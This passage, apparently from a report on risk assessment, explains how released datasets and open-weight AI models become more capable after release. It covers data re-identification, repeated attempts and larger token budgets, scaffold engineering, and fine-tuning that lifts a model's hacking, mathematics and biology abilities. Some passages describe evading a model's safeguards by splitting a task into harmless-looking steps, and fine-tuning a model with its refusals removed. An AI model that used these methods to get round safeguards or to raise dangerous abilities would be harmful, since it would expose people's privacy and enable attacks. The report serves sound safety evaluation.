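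This test applied different techniques to the same data, so it measures the effect of a better technique more cleanly than the historical cases do. It probably overstates how many ordinary pseudonymous users an attacker could find, because people who link their LinkedIn profile are not trying to hide and every user in the test had a matching profile in the set. On the harder task of linking the same person's comments across different film forums on Reddit, the older method identified no users at 99% precision, while the language models identified 2.8%.

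The team also gave the task to AI agents that could search the open web. The agents correctly identified 226 of 338 Hacker News users, named the wrong person for 25, and gave no answer for most of the rest. Each attempt cost between $1 and $4. The researchers stress that the models used the same clues a human investigator would, but at lower cost. Similarly, a method for extracting dangerous abilities from AI models that only experts can afford at first may later become cheap enough for anyone.

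A real release had already shown the same weakness. On 4 December 2025, Anthropic published transcripts of 1,250 interviews about how people use AI at work, 125 of them with scientists, after removing some identifying details. Li (2026), in *Agentic LLMs as Powerful Deanonymizers*, picked out 24 interviews in which scientists discussed published work and used a language model with web search to look for the publications. The model found the right publication for six of the interviews. Each transcript took about four minutes and cost less than 50 cents. The model's safeguards did not prevent this because Li split the job into steps that each looked harmless. Li told Anthropic about the problem the day after the release.

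Lermen and colleagues later tried to identify the scientists in 33 of the transcripts and identified nine, without splitting up the task. They had to check the matches by hand and could not confirm them all with certainty. Li expects the number of identifiable interviewees to grow as they publish papers that were unfinished when they were interviewed, and had already found one likely case.

Anthropic replied that the participants had agreed to the release of their raw transcripts, and called the redaction "an additional courtesy, not a privacy safeguard". By that account it had never promised anonymity, but the interviewer's script for general workforce participants assured them that nothing they said would be personally attributed to them.

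Better redaction would help only partly. *RAT-Bench* (Krčo, Yao and colleagues, 2026) tested 12 anonymisation tools on invented texts about people with realistic combinations of characteristics. A language model then tried to work out who each text described. No tool eliminated the risk. The re-identification rate was 44% when identifying details appeared in a standard form and 69% when they did not. British guidance now tells publishers to consider language models when they test whether a determined outsider could identify people in their data.

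### How long the releases lasted

Machine learning has also worked on much older data. *Feasibility of Reidentifying Individuals in Large National Physical Activity Data Sets* describes a 2018 test on activity-tracker readings from a US health survey of 2003–04. Using demographic details as well as the readings, a program trained on some days of the survey matched 94.9% of adults to their readings from other days. With age and sex as the only demographic details, it matched 32%. A real attacker would need separate readings from a person whose name they knew.

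The table sets this case beside the others.

| Release | Published | Protection | Technique | Broken | Share exposed |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| AOL searches | August 2006 | Numbers in place of names | Reading the searches | Within days | 1 confirmed of 658,000 users |
| Netflix ratings | October 2006 | Names removed, sampling, small changes | Weighted matching with public ratings | 2006 | 2 of about 50 IMDb users tried |
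| Pooled DNA statistics | Up to 2008 | Averaging over participants | Adding up small shifts at many positions | August 2008 | All contributors to laboratory mixtures of more than 40 people |
| Activity-tracker readings | Survey of 2003–04 | Identifying health information removed | Machine learning | 2018 | 94.9% of adults, in a test within the dataset |
| 2010 census tables | 2011 | Swapping and totals | Solving equations | 2018 | 97 million records rebuilt with certainty; race and ethnicity inferred for 0.6 to 2.3 million of the most exposed people |
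| Anthropic interviews | December 2025 | Some details removed | Language model with web search | One day later | 6 of 125 scientists, then 9 |

The delays run from one day to more than a decade, and not all of that time went into inventing techniques. Dinur and Nissim's theorem was eight years old when the Bureau published its tables, and according to *Equitable differential privacy*, the Bureau first ran its attack in 2018, seven years after publication. Web-searching language models were already on sale when Anthropic released its interviews. In both cases, a reviewer who tried the known methods could have found the problem before release. Much of a long delay may be time in which nobody made a serious attempt, and an AI model could seem harmless for years after its release for the same reason.

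The dates also show only when someone announced a success, and an earlier attacker may have kept quiet. The table includes only releases that somebody broke, so it cannot show how long a typical release lasts.

### How common successful attacks are

The best-known attempt to count successful attacks is *A Systematic Review of Re-Identification Attacks on Health Data* (El Emam, Jonker and colleagues, 2011). The researchers screened about 1,500 articles and found 14 in which someone had re-identified people, six of them involving health data. On average, the attackers re-identified 26% of the records, or 34% in the health datasets. These averages mean little because they combine an attack that found 18 of 20 people with others that sought only one person out of hundreds of thousands, and because the uncertainty range for the 26% figure is 5% to 48%.

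Only two of the 14 attacks targeted data that the publisher had de-identified to an accepted standard. One such standard is the US "Safe Harbor" rule for health records, which requires publishers to remove 18 kinds of detail, including names, exact dates and most of the postcode. The Massachusetts hospital records would not have met this rule, and neither would the Netflix ratings, which included dates. In the one attack on health records that met the rule, researchers correctly identified two people out of 15,000, or 0.013%.

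El Emam and colleagues concluded that the evidence was too limited to show whether de-identification works, and that publishers should keep using the best current methods. They left out genetic data because existing methods gave it no strong protection. A 2015 correction added that El Emam had founded Privacy Analytics, a de-identification company. This connection is a reason to check the review's choices, but its figures for individual attacks come from published studies that others can read.

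In 2014 Ann Cavoukian and Daniel Castro published a report arguing that de-identification works. Arvind Narayanan, who had helped to re-identify people in the Netflix data, and Edward Felten answered in *No silver bullet* (2014) that there was no evidence for this in theory or in practice. They called attempts to measure its effectiveness unscientific because such attempts assume artificial limits on an attacker's knowledge and methods. El Emam and Arbuckle, in *De-Identification*, objected that nobody had called it a silver bullet, and defended it as a key way to share data responsibly.

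The two sides disagree about what a low re-identification rate such as 0.013% shows. It measures what one team achieved with the outside data and matching methods it had around 2010. That may be good enough for a hospital that shares records under contract with a few researchers and can end the arrangement, but it is a weaker assurance for a public release. Narayanan, Huey and Felten (2015) argue in *A Precautionary Approach to Big Data Privacy* that the risk keeps growing after publication unless the publisher used a method with provable guarantees.

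Nobody knows how many de-identified datasets exist, or how many of them people have tried to break. Fourteen successful attacks would be alarming if only 100 datasets had been released, but reassuring if skilled attackers had seriously tested 100,000. Failed attacks rarely get published, which makes de-identification look less safe than it is, but criminals and companies also have reason to hide their successes, which has the opposite effect. El Emam and colleagues calculated that 23 unpublished attacks with a 10% success rate would be enough to significantly lower the average success rate they found.

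A publisher therefore cannot use the famous failures to estimate the odds that a new release will be broken. They better indicate which releases are at risk, because the large failures involved many details about each person or a very large number of statistics about the same people. If nobody has yet broken a release of that kind, this is reassuring only to the extent that capable people have tried, and tried again since the methods improved.

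## How more computing and better tools raise what a fixed model can do

Identifying more people in an old dataset requires new outside information or a better way of matching, but whoever holds an AI model's weights can get more out of it just by letting it work longer or try more often. Both use more run-time compute, the computing a model uses while working on a task, usually counted in tokens. People can also write better prompts and build a better scaffold, and none of these methods changes the weights.

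### Many attempts at one task

Language models choose each token partly at random, so a model that fails a task may solve it on the next try. Suppose it succeeds with probability *p* on each independent attempt. The chance that at least one of *k* attempts succeeds, which researchers call pass@k, is:

$$\text{pass@}k = 1 - (1 - p)^k$$

A model with a 1% chance of success per attempt has a 63% chance of succeeding at least once in 100 attempts, and a 95% chance in 300. Testers who gave it ten attempts would have a 90% chance of seeing no successes.

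In practice nobody knows *p*, so testers estimate pass@k from a limited number of runs. If they make *n* attempts at a task and *c* of them succeed, they calculate the chance that *k* of those attempts, picked at random, include at least one success:

$$\text{pass@}k = 1 - \frac{\binom{n-c}{k}}{\binom{n}{k}}$$

With two successes in 12 attempts, pass@5 is 68%. Testers then average the results across all tasks. If every attempt at a task fails, the formula gives zero for that task, even though the model might have succeeded with more attempts.

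For a single task, pass@k climbs quickly once *k* is large enough and then levels off near 100%. Across a benchmark, pass@k rises more steadily because the tasks differ in difficulty. For example, a benchmark might have four equal groups of tasks, which a model solves on 10%, 1%, 0.1% and 0.01% of its attempts.

| Attempts per task | Share of tasks solved |
|---|---|
| 1 | 3% |
| 10 | 19% |
| 100 | 43% |
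| 1,000 | 68% |
| 10,000 | 91% |

Each tenfold increase in attempts brings roughly one more group of tasks within reach and adds 16 to 25 percentage points to the success rate, so success grows roughly with the logarithm of the number of attempts. This pattern depends on the task set including very hard tasks. *How Do Large Language Monkeys Get Their Power (Laws)?* (2025) proves that average success grows slowly and regularly, following a power law, if and only if the distribution of the tasks' single-attempt success rates also follows a power law near zero. *More Bang for the Buck* (2026) reports that the share of tasks still unsolved after *k* attempts then shrinks in proportion to *k*^(−α), where α depends on how common the hardest tasks are. If α is 0.3, every tenfold increase in attempts halves the unsolved share.

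Real models behave much like this. In *Large Language Monkeys*, Brown, Juravsky and colleagues (2024) gave an open-weight DeepSeek model a set of real software faults to fix. It fixed 15.9% of them with one attempt each and 56% with 250. The best system of the time, which used stronger closed models, fixed 43% with one attempt. Gemma-2B, a very small model, solved 0.02% of a set of competitive programming problems with one attempt each and 7.1% with 10,000. But repetition helps only if the model has some chance of success on each attempt. The Pythia models, which had probably seen less code in training, solved none of the same programming problems even with 10,000 attempts.

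### One long attempt

An attacker can also spend the same tokens on a single long attempt, in which the model explores, tests its work and fixes its mistakes. For 211 software tasks and 78 hacking tasks, AISI compared the time skilled people take with the fewest tokens any model needed. Tasks that take people ten times as long needed roughly five to ten times as many tokens, though there was much variation around this trend.

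A fixed budget therefore cuts off the longest tasks first. If a benchmark's tasks range from a few minutes to many hours, each increase in the budget lets the model finish some more of them, so its success rate rises gradually, as it does with repeated attempts.

Long attempts become less productive, though. *When Agents Slow Down* (2026) compares solutions on the Elo scale used in chess, where a 400-point lead means ten-to-one odds of having the better solution. Making ten times as many independent attempts always adds 400 points, because the larger set is ten times as likely to contain the best solution. All four systems kept improving as their budgets rose from 100,000 to 100 million tokens. But by the largest budgets they were gaining less than 400 points per tenfold increase, so it would have been better to spend the extra tokens on new independent attempts.

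More thinking can even lower a score. In *When More Thinking Hurts* (2026), two older open models did best on competition mathematics problems with about 12,000 tokens per problem, and got worse with more. Someone who downloads a model has to find out which tasks benefit from more computing and how best to use it.

### What AISI found when it raised the budget

Most tests of hacking ability used to set modest token limits because older models soon got stuck and wasted any extra tokens. In March 2026, AISI's *Evidence for inference scaling in AI cyber tasks* reported that recent models no longer did this. AISI raised its limit to 50 million tokens per attempt, while the security company Irregular allowed 1,000 turns on its own tasks. Models can read only a limited amount of text at once, so both organizations used software that replaced earlier parts of the work with a summary.

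In AISI's tests, each doubling of the token budget raised the success rate by about the same number of percentage points. For about 8% of the tasks, the models succeeded only after the limit rose from 10 million to 50 million tokens. Runs at the higher limit cost about $10 on average and always less than $60. A lone attacker could afford that for a single target, but testers face a higher total cost because they need several runs on each of many tasks. AISI cautions that it made too few runs to estimate success rates precisely.

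In *How Inference Compute Shapes Frontier LLM Evaluation*, McFadyen, Jorgensen and colleagues (2026) extended AISI's work beyond hacking. They tested six closed models from Anthropic and OpenAI on five other benchmarks, using the same simple scaffold throughout. Each model made ten attempts at each task and could submit unlimited answers in each attempt. In half the attempts, they told the model whether each answer was right. The table shows how much the average score rose above the score with a typical published budget.

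| Benchmark | Content | Typical budget (tokens) | Raised budget (tokens) | Average gain (points) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Humanity's Last Exam | Expert questions | 64,000 | 5 million | 11.9 |
| FrontierMath | Advanced mathematics | 1 million | 10 million | 11.7 |
| TerminalBench | Command-line tasks | Up to 7.3 million | 10 million | 1.3 |
| SWE-Bench Pro | Software engineering | Up to 16 million | 30 million | 0.3 |
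| HealthBench | Medical conversations | 16,000 | 10 million | 0.3 |

The FrontierMath figure comes from only 12 problems and varied widely between models. The small gains on the two software benchmarks partly reflect their high starting budgets. When AISI started from 1 million tokens instead, raising the budget to 10 million improved performance on those benchmarks by about 25%. HealthBench's typical budget was tiny, but increasing it more than 600-fold still added almost nothing.

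Hacking scores kept rising the longest. McFadyen and colleagues reused AISI's results for ten models on 71 hacking tasks, and all ten models' scores were still rising at 50 million tokens.

AISI also expresses the effect as a time horizon. A model's time horizon here is the length of the tasks it completes 80% of the time, measured by how long they take a skilled human. One recent model's horizon on hacking tasks rose from about 40 minutes with 2.5 million tokens to about 4 hours with 50 million. For the most capable models, AISI's estimate rose from roughly 2 hours to 14. The 14-hour figure is uncertain because AISI had few tasks that long. AISI's earlier post *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?* says that the longest task in the set took 12 hours and only six took 8 hours or more.

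AISI still uses the limit of 2.5 million tokens when it tracks progress over time. Without the limit, the latest models solve so many of the tasks that AISI cannot calculate a horizon. AISI acknowledges that the limit and its simple scaffold understate what the models can do. The resulting estimates are suitable for comparing models, but not for deciding whether to release one.

The longest tests are AISI's simulated attacks on whole networks. *Measuring AI Agents’ Progress on Multi-Step Cyber Attack Scenarios* covers seven models from August 2024 to February 2026. Raising the budget from 10 million to 100 million tokens increased the number of steps completed by up to 59%, with no sign of levelling off, and required no special skill from the person running the model. The best single run completed 22 of the 32 steps in an attack on a company network. On a simulated industrial control system,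 even the most recent models averaged fewer than two of seven steps.

Later models got further in the attack on the company network. No model could complete it with fewer than 30 million tokens, so a test with the common limit of a few million would have suggested that none could complete it at all.

### Gains that come from a newer model

A larger computing budget increases what people can get from a model that is already public. Newer models also score higher, but their scores don't measure how much more people can get from an older model. Reports of rapid progress in AI hacking often combine the two effects.

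AISI's simulated network attack lets us compare the effect of a better model with that of a larger computing budget. With the budget fixed at 10 million tokens, the average number of steps completed rose from 1.7 for OpenAI's GPT-4o, released in 2024, to 9.8 for Anthropic's Opus 4.6, released in February 2026. Changing the model multiplied the score almost sixfold, while ten times the budget added at most 59%. AISI's *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (December 2026) reported another gain from newer models. Zero Energy is AISI's hardest simulated network, with stronger defences than the earlier one and no deliberately planted way in. With their safeguards against hacking switched off, GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra broke into it in every completed run, while the older GPT-5.6 Sol never succeeded.

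Versions of a model can share a name but have different weights. AISI tested two versions of Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview, and only the later one completed both of the simulated networks that AISI used in early 2026. That improvement came from different weights, so it is not evidence that someone could have got the same result from the first version.

Newer models also make better use of a large token budget. Over the past year, the trend in AISI's time horizons was about 60% steeper with 50 million tokens per task than with 2.5 million. McFadyen and colleagues found that newer models gained mostly by solving harder tasks and solving them more reliably, and that they used tokens more efficiently on only some benchmarks. On FrontierMath, the two oldest models levelled off while later ones generally kept improving. The Machine Intelligence Research Institute's *Inference Scaling and the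 Future of Training Compute Thresholds* finds such a plateau among models from every release period it covers.

Given these findings, a large token budget can improve old weights only to a limited extent. Someone who spends 50 million tokens on a model from 2024 should not expect the gains that AISI measured on models from 2026. But open models are improving too, so a token limit that was adequate for testing one generation may be too low for the next.

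### Why tasks with a clear check gain most

More attempts help only if someone can recognise the successful one. Brown and colleagues showed this with Llama-3-8B, a small open model, on mathematics problems. With 100 attempts per problem, the model produced at least one right answer for 82.9% of the problems, and with 10,000 attempts it did so for 98.4%. The researchers then tried to pick out the right answers automatically, by majority vote or with a second model trained to score them. Going from 100 to 10,000 attempts improved the results of these methods at most from 40.5% to 41.4%, because they could not find the extra right answers among thousands of wrong ones.

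A program that runs or a mathematical proof that a computer can verify avoids this problem. So do many hacking tasks, because an attacker who gains access or recovers a hidden file knows the attack has worked. The model can often see this too, and try another approach if the attack fails. In McFadyen and colleagues' tests, feedback made the most difference on Humanity's Last Exam. Models gained 15.5 points from a larger budget when the testers told them whether each answer was right, and 8.3 points without that feedback.

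HealthBench shows most clearly what happens when a model cannot check its answers. A panel of doctors wrote criteria for judging the model's reply in each medical conversation, but the model cannot test its reply on a patient. All six models levelled off within the typical budget of 16,000 tokens. When McFadyen and colleagues split the full budget into ten attempts and counted only the best reply from each set, the share that passed their cut-off rose from 50% to 78%, but a user without the doctors' criteria could not have known which reply was best. In the tests without feedback, models often reached a good answer and then replaced it with a worse one.

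The difference also appears within computer security. *Beyond Success Rate* (2026) compares a benchmark of hacking puzzles with one in which models investigate attacks on a company's systems. Success on the puzzles rose with spending, but in the investigations Claude Opus 4.8 scored highest while using about a tenth as many tokens as the DeepSeek models. Because the second result compares different models, it doesn't show whether any one of them would have done better with more tokens.

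None of these studies measured help with making biological weapons. Feedback is much slower there than in hacking, since a mistake in a laboratory procedure may not show until the experiment fails days later. Run-time compute would therefore probably bring smaller gains, but the HealthBench figures are not a good estimate of them, because HealthBench tests a different kind of knowledge.

### Five ways to improve a hacking agent

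Testers can measure much of the effect of a larger budget before release by paying for longer runs. Better software is harder to allow for, because nobody may have written it yet. Wei, Stroebl and colleagues (2025), in *Dynamic Risk Assessments for Offensive Cybersecurity Agents*, tested how far an attacker could improve a hacking agent (a model with a scaffold that lets it act by itself) on a small budget. They gave the attacker no expert advice and no stronger model to learn from. The agent ran on Qwen2.5-32B-Coder, a mid-sized open-weight model from the Chinese company Alibaba, and improved in five ways:

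1. It tried each task again from the beginning.
2. It took more steps within each attempt.
3. It read the record of a failed attempt and rewrote its own instructions for the next one.
4. It trained on its own successful attempts at practice tasks. This was the only method that changed the weights.
5. It redesigned its workflow, meaning the order in which it plans, reasons and uses tools, and kept the version that scored best on practice tasks.

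Which of these methods an attacker can use depends on the target. Someone with their own copy of a program can reset it after every failure and try again. A live system may lock an account or block the attacker after a few failures, so Wei and colleagues assume that the attacker gets only one attempt. Under that assumption, the attacker can't retry or rewrite the instructions after a failure, but can still allow the model more steps, or train it and improve its workflow in advance.

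The main test used 36 tasks from InterCode, a collection of hacking puzzles from a contest for high-school students, and another 54 served as practice. With one attempt of up to 20 steps, the unimproved agent solved 58% of the test tasks on average. Wei and colleagues then allowed each method 8 GPU-hours (one high-end AI chip running for eight hours), which cost less than $36. The best result was more than 40% above the starting score, an increase from about 21 tasks to 29 or more.

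Rewriting the instructions worked best. It needed only one extra request to the model after each failure and made better use of attempts than repeating them did. The budget covered at most 15 such rounds, or 33 plain attempts of 20 steps each. Allowing 50 steps per attempt cut the number of attempts to five. When the agent had only one attempt, its score stopped rising at 40 steps, and Wei and colleagues often saw it repeat the same command without making progress.

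The methods that prepare an agent in advance used up the computing budget quickly. Training and checking the new weights took 7.1 GPU-hours, and each redesign of the workflow took about two. These methods matter more when the target cannot be reset, or when attackers can spread the computing over many targets.

Part of the 40% gain comes from the method of counting, because the starting score counts one attempt while the improved score counts a success on any of several. Counting any success is a fair measure of the danger to a program that an attacker can copy, but it overstates the danger to a live system. The test was also small, and its puzzles were easy by the standards of professional hacking. However, the figure may understate what attackers could gain, since $36 is a tiny budget and Wei and colleagues tried only simple versions of each method.

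Developers' tests had covered part of this range. OpenAI counted success within 12 attempts when it tested its o3 and o4-mini models, and Anthropic allowed 30 for Claude 3.7 Sonnet. Neither company let the agent rewrite its instructions or redesign its workflow. Wei and colleagues recommend that testers at least keep raising the number of attempts and steps until the score stops rising, and publish evidence that it has stopped.

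### What five weeks of engineering added

People can improve a scaffold more freely than Wei and colleagues' automated methods could. In late 2024, Palisade Research, an American organisation that studies dangerous AI abilities, tried to raise scores on InterCode. In *Hacking CTFs with Plain Agents*, Turtayev, Petrov and colleagues (2024) used a fixed version of GPT-4o from August of that year. GPT-4o is a closed model, but the work left its weights unchanged, as the same work on an open model would.

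| Set-up, all with GPT-4o | Tasks solved |
|---|---|
| Original scaffold, one attempt | 30% |
| Original scaffold, ten attempts | 50% |
| Better tools, and a written thought before each action | 83% |
| The same with a planning step, more turns and five attempts | 92% |

The work took about five weeks and used methods other researchers had already published. The largest improvement came from having the model write down its reasoning before each action, along with practical fixes such as installing common tools and letting the model see everything it had done so far. A more elaborate method, which explored several lines of attack at once and kept the most promising, did no better than the simpler design.

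Palisade compares its headline score of 95% with earlier scores of 29% and 40%. That comparison overstates the effect of better elicitation, because the models differed. Google DeepMind scored 29% with Gemini 1.0, InterCode's creators scored 40% with GPT-4, and Palisade reached 95% by using a newer OpenAI model, o1-preview, for planning. A later Palisade paper attributes the 40% to GPT-4o, but InterCode's creators published that score in 2023, before GPT-4o existed. The rise from 30% to 92% is still large and is the fairer measure of better elicitation.

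The models may also have seen some of the puzzles in training. When Palisade asked its agent to submit answers without solving anything, it got nine right, although seven of those tasks were very easy. GPT-4o could have used memorised answers under every set-up, so they are unlikely to explain most of the rise. A greater limitation is that the puzzles are at high-school level. Repairing a scaffold can reveal that a model already has hacking skills at that level without giving it the skills of a professional.

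Project Zero, a Google security team, had raised published scores by a similar amount before Palisade did. Meta had reported in 2024 that models succeeded in 5% of tests on one common type of memory error and 24% of tests on a harder type. Project Zero raised these scores to 100% and 76%. Petrov and Volkov (2025), in *Evaluating AI cyber capabilities with crowdsourced elicitation*, attribute the increase to simple changes to the agent.

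### Search by many people

A team that builds a test also tends to build the scaffold for it, and may miss something an outsider would notice. In March 2025, Petrov and Volkov opened this work to outsiders by adding AI teams to two public hacking contests, with $7,500 in total prizes.

The first contest had 20 puzzles. The organisers chose the difficulty so that an agent Palisade had built earlier would solve about half, but it solved 14, and four of the seven agents that entered solved 19. One of the four came from a team that had spent about 500 hours building its scaffold, and another from a competitor who had spent 17 hours. Palisade's own second entry, an off-the-shelf coding agent with suitable prompts, also solved 19. The puzzles were too easy to show whether the extra hours had helped.

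The second contest was harder, with 62 puzzles and more than 8,000 human teams. CAI, the scaffold that had taken 500 hours, solved 20 puzzles and finished ahead of about 90% of the human teams. Palisade's three agents solved five, three and two, mainly because about two-thirds of the puzzles required the agent to work with another machine over a network, and Palisade had not designed its scaffolds for that. A tester who saw only Palisade's scores would have greatly underestimated how well AI agents could solve these puzzles.

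The agents ran on different models, so these results do not measure how much a large group of people can get out of one model. The crowd was also small. Palisade invited nine companies that build AI hacking tools. None accepted, though one uninvited company entered. A contest that gave every team the same open weights would better test what happens after a release.

Most users will not match the best team. *Understanding Human-AI Collaboration in Cybersecurity Competitions* (2026) describes a live contest in which players worked with AI assistants. Poor prompts and missing background information often limited the players more than the model's reasoning did. But a good scaffold contains much of the skill that such users lack, and people can copy it. CAI's developers presented theirs as an open tool in April 2025, a few weeks after the contests, so others could benefit from those 500 hours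 of work without repeating them.

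## How further training raises what released weights can do

Further training changes a model's weights, unlike longer runs and better scaffolds. People who have downloaded the weights can train the model further and publish the result for others to use. How much this adds to the model's capabilities depends on what the developer's training left undone and what the model learned in the first place.

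### Three ways to train a finished model

A developer first trains a model to predict the next token in a huge collection of text, a stage called pre-training. Most outsiders can afford only the shorter kinds of training that come afterwards.

In supervised fine-tuning, the trainer collects questions with good answers and adjusts the weights to make those answers more probable. For a question *x* and an example answer made up of the tokens *y*₁, *y*₂ and so on, training reduces this quantity:

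$$L = -\sum_{t} \log P(y_t \mid x, y_{<t})$$

*P* is the probability the model assigns to each token of the answer, given the question and the tokens before it. The model can learn facts, a format or a way of working from the examples, but somebody has to supply those examples.

Reinforcement learning instead needs a way to score answers. The model attempts each task many times, and training makes the steps in its high-scoring attempts more likely. Wei and colleagues' hacking agent learned from its own successes in a similar way. If a model solves a puzzle on 5% of its attempts, 100 attempts give the trainer about five successes to reinforce. The trainer has nothing to reinforce if the model never solves the puzzle and the scoring gives no credit for partial progress.

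A third method, distillation, is supervised fine-tuning on answers that a stronger model has written. This is much cheaper than paying experts. It also gets more out of the same released weights over time, as better models become available to write the answers. Kaunismaa, Hughes and colleagues found in *Eliciting Harmful Capabilities by Fine-Tuning on Safeguarded Outputs* that even harmless-looking outputs of stronger closed models can raise the dangerous abilities of open ones.

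### Llama 2 and school mathematics

Meta released the weights of Llama 2 in July 2023. In Meta's report, *Llama 2* (2023), the smallest version, with 7 billion parameters, scored 14.6% on GSM8K, a set of school word problems, and 2.5% on MATH, a set of competition problems. Several groups then fine-tuned the same weights on mathematics. By March 2024, Li, Wang and colleagues had raised the scores to 82.6% and 40.6%, as reported in *Common 7B Language Models Already Possess Strong Math Capabilities* (2024).

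| Version of Llama-2-7B | GSM8K | MATH |
|---|---|---|
| As released, July 2023 | 14.6% | 2.5% |
| WizardMath, 2023 | 54.9% | 10.7% |
| MetaMath, 2023 | 66.5% | 19.8% |
| Li and colleagues, March 2024 | 82.6% | 40.6% |

The last score on MATH is close to the 42.5% that OpenAI first reported for GPT-4. Li and colleagues had GPT-4 Turbo, a later version, write new questions modelled on the benchmarks' practice problems, check them and work out the answers. They trained on 960,000 such questions for GSM8K and 480,000 for MATH. OpenAI introduced GPT-4 Turbo in November 2023, so nobody could have used this method when Meta released Llama 2.

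Most of the ability seems to have been in the weights already. Li and colleagues lightly fine-tuned the model on 7,500 examples and had it answer each question 256 times. At least one answer was right for 97.7% of the GSM8K questions and 72.0% of the MATH questions, but a single answer was right only 49.5% of the time on GSM8K and 7.9% on MATH. As they added training examples, the single-answer scores rose steeply while the 256-answer scores stayed roughly flat. The added training made the model more consistent at solving problems it could already solve some of the time. It closed about half of the original gap between the two scores on MATH and about two-thirds on GSM8K.

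Lucky guesses inflate the 256-answer scores somewhat, because grading checks only each final answer. But a tester who samples many answers before release can get an early indication of what the model might do reliably after further training.

The gains were also narrower than they appear in the table, because training on easy problems did little to improve performance on hard ones. On a Hungarian school-leaving exam, a 70-billion-parameter version scored 22% after training on GSM8K-style questions alone. Training on a mixture of these and harder questions raised its score to 65%, compared with 68% for GPT-4.

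### Fewer examples, stronger models

Later work needed far less data. In *s1*, Muennighoff, Yang and colleagues (2025) fine-tuned Qwen2.5-32B-Instruct, an open model from Alibaba, on 1,000 questions with step-by-step solutions from one of Google's Gemini models. Training took 26 minutes on 16 high-end chips, or about seven chip-hours, which would cost roughly $30 at the price Wei and colleagues paid for computing. On the 30 problems of a 2024 American mathematics competition, the model's correct answers rose from 8 to 15.

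The team then made the model keep thinking when it would otherwise stop, and it got two more answers right. Wu (2025), in *It's Not That Simple. An Analysis of Simple Test-Time Scaling*, doubts that this technique does much. Wu found that most of the apparent benefit of longer thinking in such models comes from comparing them with versions whose thinking was cut short. This objection does not apply to the gain from training.

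A grading model graded only 53.6% of the 1,000 example solutions as correct, so the trained model can't have learned mainly from their answers. It probably learned to work through a problem at length and check its work, using mathematics it had already learned. Training on the full pool of 59,000 examples added little, but training on 1,000 chosen from it at random gave much worse results than training on the 1,000 chosen carefully.

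Newer models have shown similar gains. *Scaling Laws of Synthetic Data for Language Models* (2025) reports that further training on machine-written mathematics problems made Llama models outperform Meta's own fine-tuned versions at every size tested. The 8-billion-parameter model matched or beat Meta's 70-billion-parameter one on mathematics benchmarks. A developer's fine-tuned release is therefore a poor guide to how capable its weights can become, even in a subject the developer had every reason to train for.

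Further training may improve mathematics more than most other skills. *Prescriptive Scaling Reveals the Evolution of Language Model Capabilities* (Zhang, Jin and colleagues, 2026) compared thousands of fine-tuned open models from 2022 to March 2026 and estimated, for each amount of pre-training compute, the score that only the top 2% of models exceed. On four of six benchmarks, a curve fitted to older models still described newer ones well. On hard mathematics, the top scores kept rising, mainly among models with the most pre-training compute. Pre-trained models without further training were already near the top scores on a test of broad knowledge, but far below them in mathematics and in following instructions.

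This evidence covers many base models, so it doesn't isolate what happened to any one set of weights. It fits the idea that post-training adds more to reasoning than to knowledge. *Continually self-improving AI* (2026) goes further and argues that no amount of post-training can bring out an ability the model never acquired in pre-training.

If that is right, cheap fine-tuning can improve a model only so far, although nobody can tell how far by inspecting the weights. But attackers can also continue pre-training the model on specialist text. *How Post-Training Shapes Biological Reasoning Models* (2026) tested this on tasks involving DNA and RNA. Extra pre-training on general biology texts made later fine-tuning and reinforcement learning more effective, and the largest gains came after reinforcement learning, on tasks unlike those in the training data. A tester who tries only one stage of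 training may miss gains that come from combining stages.

### What OpenAI got out of gpt-oss

OpenAI's study of gpt-oss is the most thorough public attempt to measure, before a release, how much further training could raise a model's dangerous abilities. Wallace and colleagues assumed a well-funded attacker who could not build such a model from scratch. They started from a nearly finished version of the larger model, gpt-oss-120b. They did not test for a third danger that OpenAI tracks, AI that improves itself, because they judged the model far from the threshold for it.

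The biology training used laboratory procedures with planted errors, public and in-house question sets, and the web-browsing tasks that OpenAI had used to train its Deep Research product. The researchers note that a novice probably could not have assembled this data.

They compared the result with a version of o3 that does not refuse and with three leading open models of mid-2025: DeepSeek R1-0528, Kimi K2 and Qwen3 Thinking. OpenAI created or adapted four of the tests. For one of these, TroubleshootingBench, scientists wrote up procedures from their own laboratory work that were not available online. SecureBio, a non-profit, ran four more tests.

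| Biology test | Fine-tuned gpt-oss against o3 | Against the open models |
|---|---|---|
| Unwritten laboratory know-how | One point better | Level with Kimi K2 |
| Finding errors in published procedures | Worse | Slightly better than DeepSeek R1 |
| Long answers on biological threats | Worse | Within the margin of error of all three |
| TroubleshootingBench | Worse | Clearly better than all three |
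| SecureBio's tests, on average | About equal | 3 to 5 points above DeepSeek R1 with a browser |

The model was fine-tuned specifically to find faults in laboratory procedures, but it still fell well short of human experts at this task. Having several copies vote on the answer brought no further improvement.

Wallace and colleagues did not fine-tune the competing open models, so they probably underestimated what those models could do. This makes gpt-oss look more dangerous by comparison, which is the safer error when judging how much danger its release added. The study also provides little evidence of how dangerous the other models would be if the same attacker fine-tuned them.

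In cybersecurity, reinforcement learning hardly helped. The team also fine-tuned gpt-oss on successful solutions from a forerunner of o3 and had it propose several actions at each step and choose the best, but no method added more than four percentage points, and no version overtook o3. From the success rates, the team estimated that an attacker would need 367 attempts per puzzle to solve 75% of the professional-level ones. That many attempts is realistic mainly against software that the attacker can copy.

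The attempt failed partly because there were no refusals to remove and the browser was little use. The model didn't try the browser in 74% of its attempts and found something helpful with it in only 4%. Most failures came from wasting time on slow commands, mishandling tools or giving up on promising approaches, rather than from a lack of hacking knowledge. OpenAI had already trained gpt-oss extensively in the general skills needed to avoid these mistakes, so a little more training on hacking puzzles made little difference. By contrast, Llama 2's developer had done little to bring out its mathematical ability. A developer that trains a model extensively before release leaves less for outsiders to gain with the same methods, though they may still gain more with better ones.

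The study also gives some evidence on whether leaving material out of pre-training helps. OpenAI had filtered hazardous biology from gpt-oss's training data and roughly halved the share of several other biology datasets. With refusals removed from both models, gpt-oss did about as well on biology as o4-mini, a closed model of similar general ability whose biology data had not been reduced in this way. Wallace and colleagues infer that the reduction had little effect, and that an attacker might gain little by putting the material back. But they did not test this, and extra biology text did help in the later results on DNA and RNA, which is a reason for caution.

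They also admit that some results are uncertain by several percentage points, that most of the tests measure harmless stand-ins for dangerous work, and that the scores leave out practical matters such as how easily an attacker can run the model. Like the *International AI Safety Report 2026*, they warn that small increases in risk can add up over successive releases. The results describe what a very capable team could do in August 2025, and a similar team might do more with the same weights and the teacher models of late 2026.

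### Larger models hide more behind their refusals

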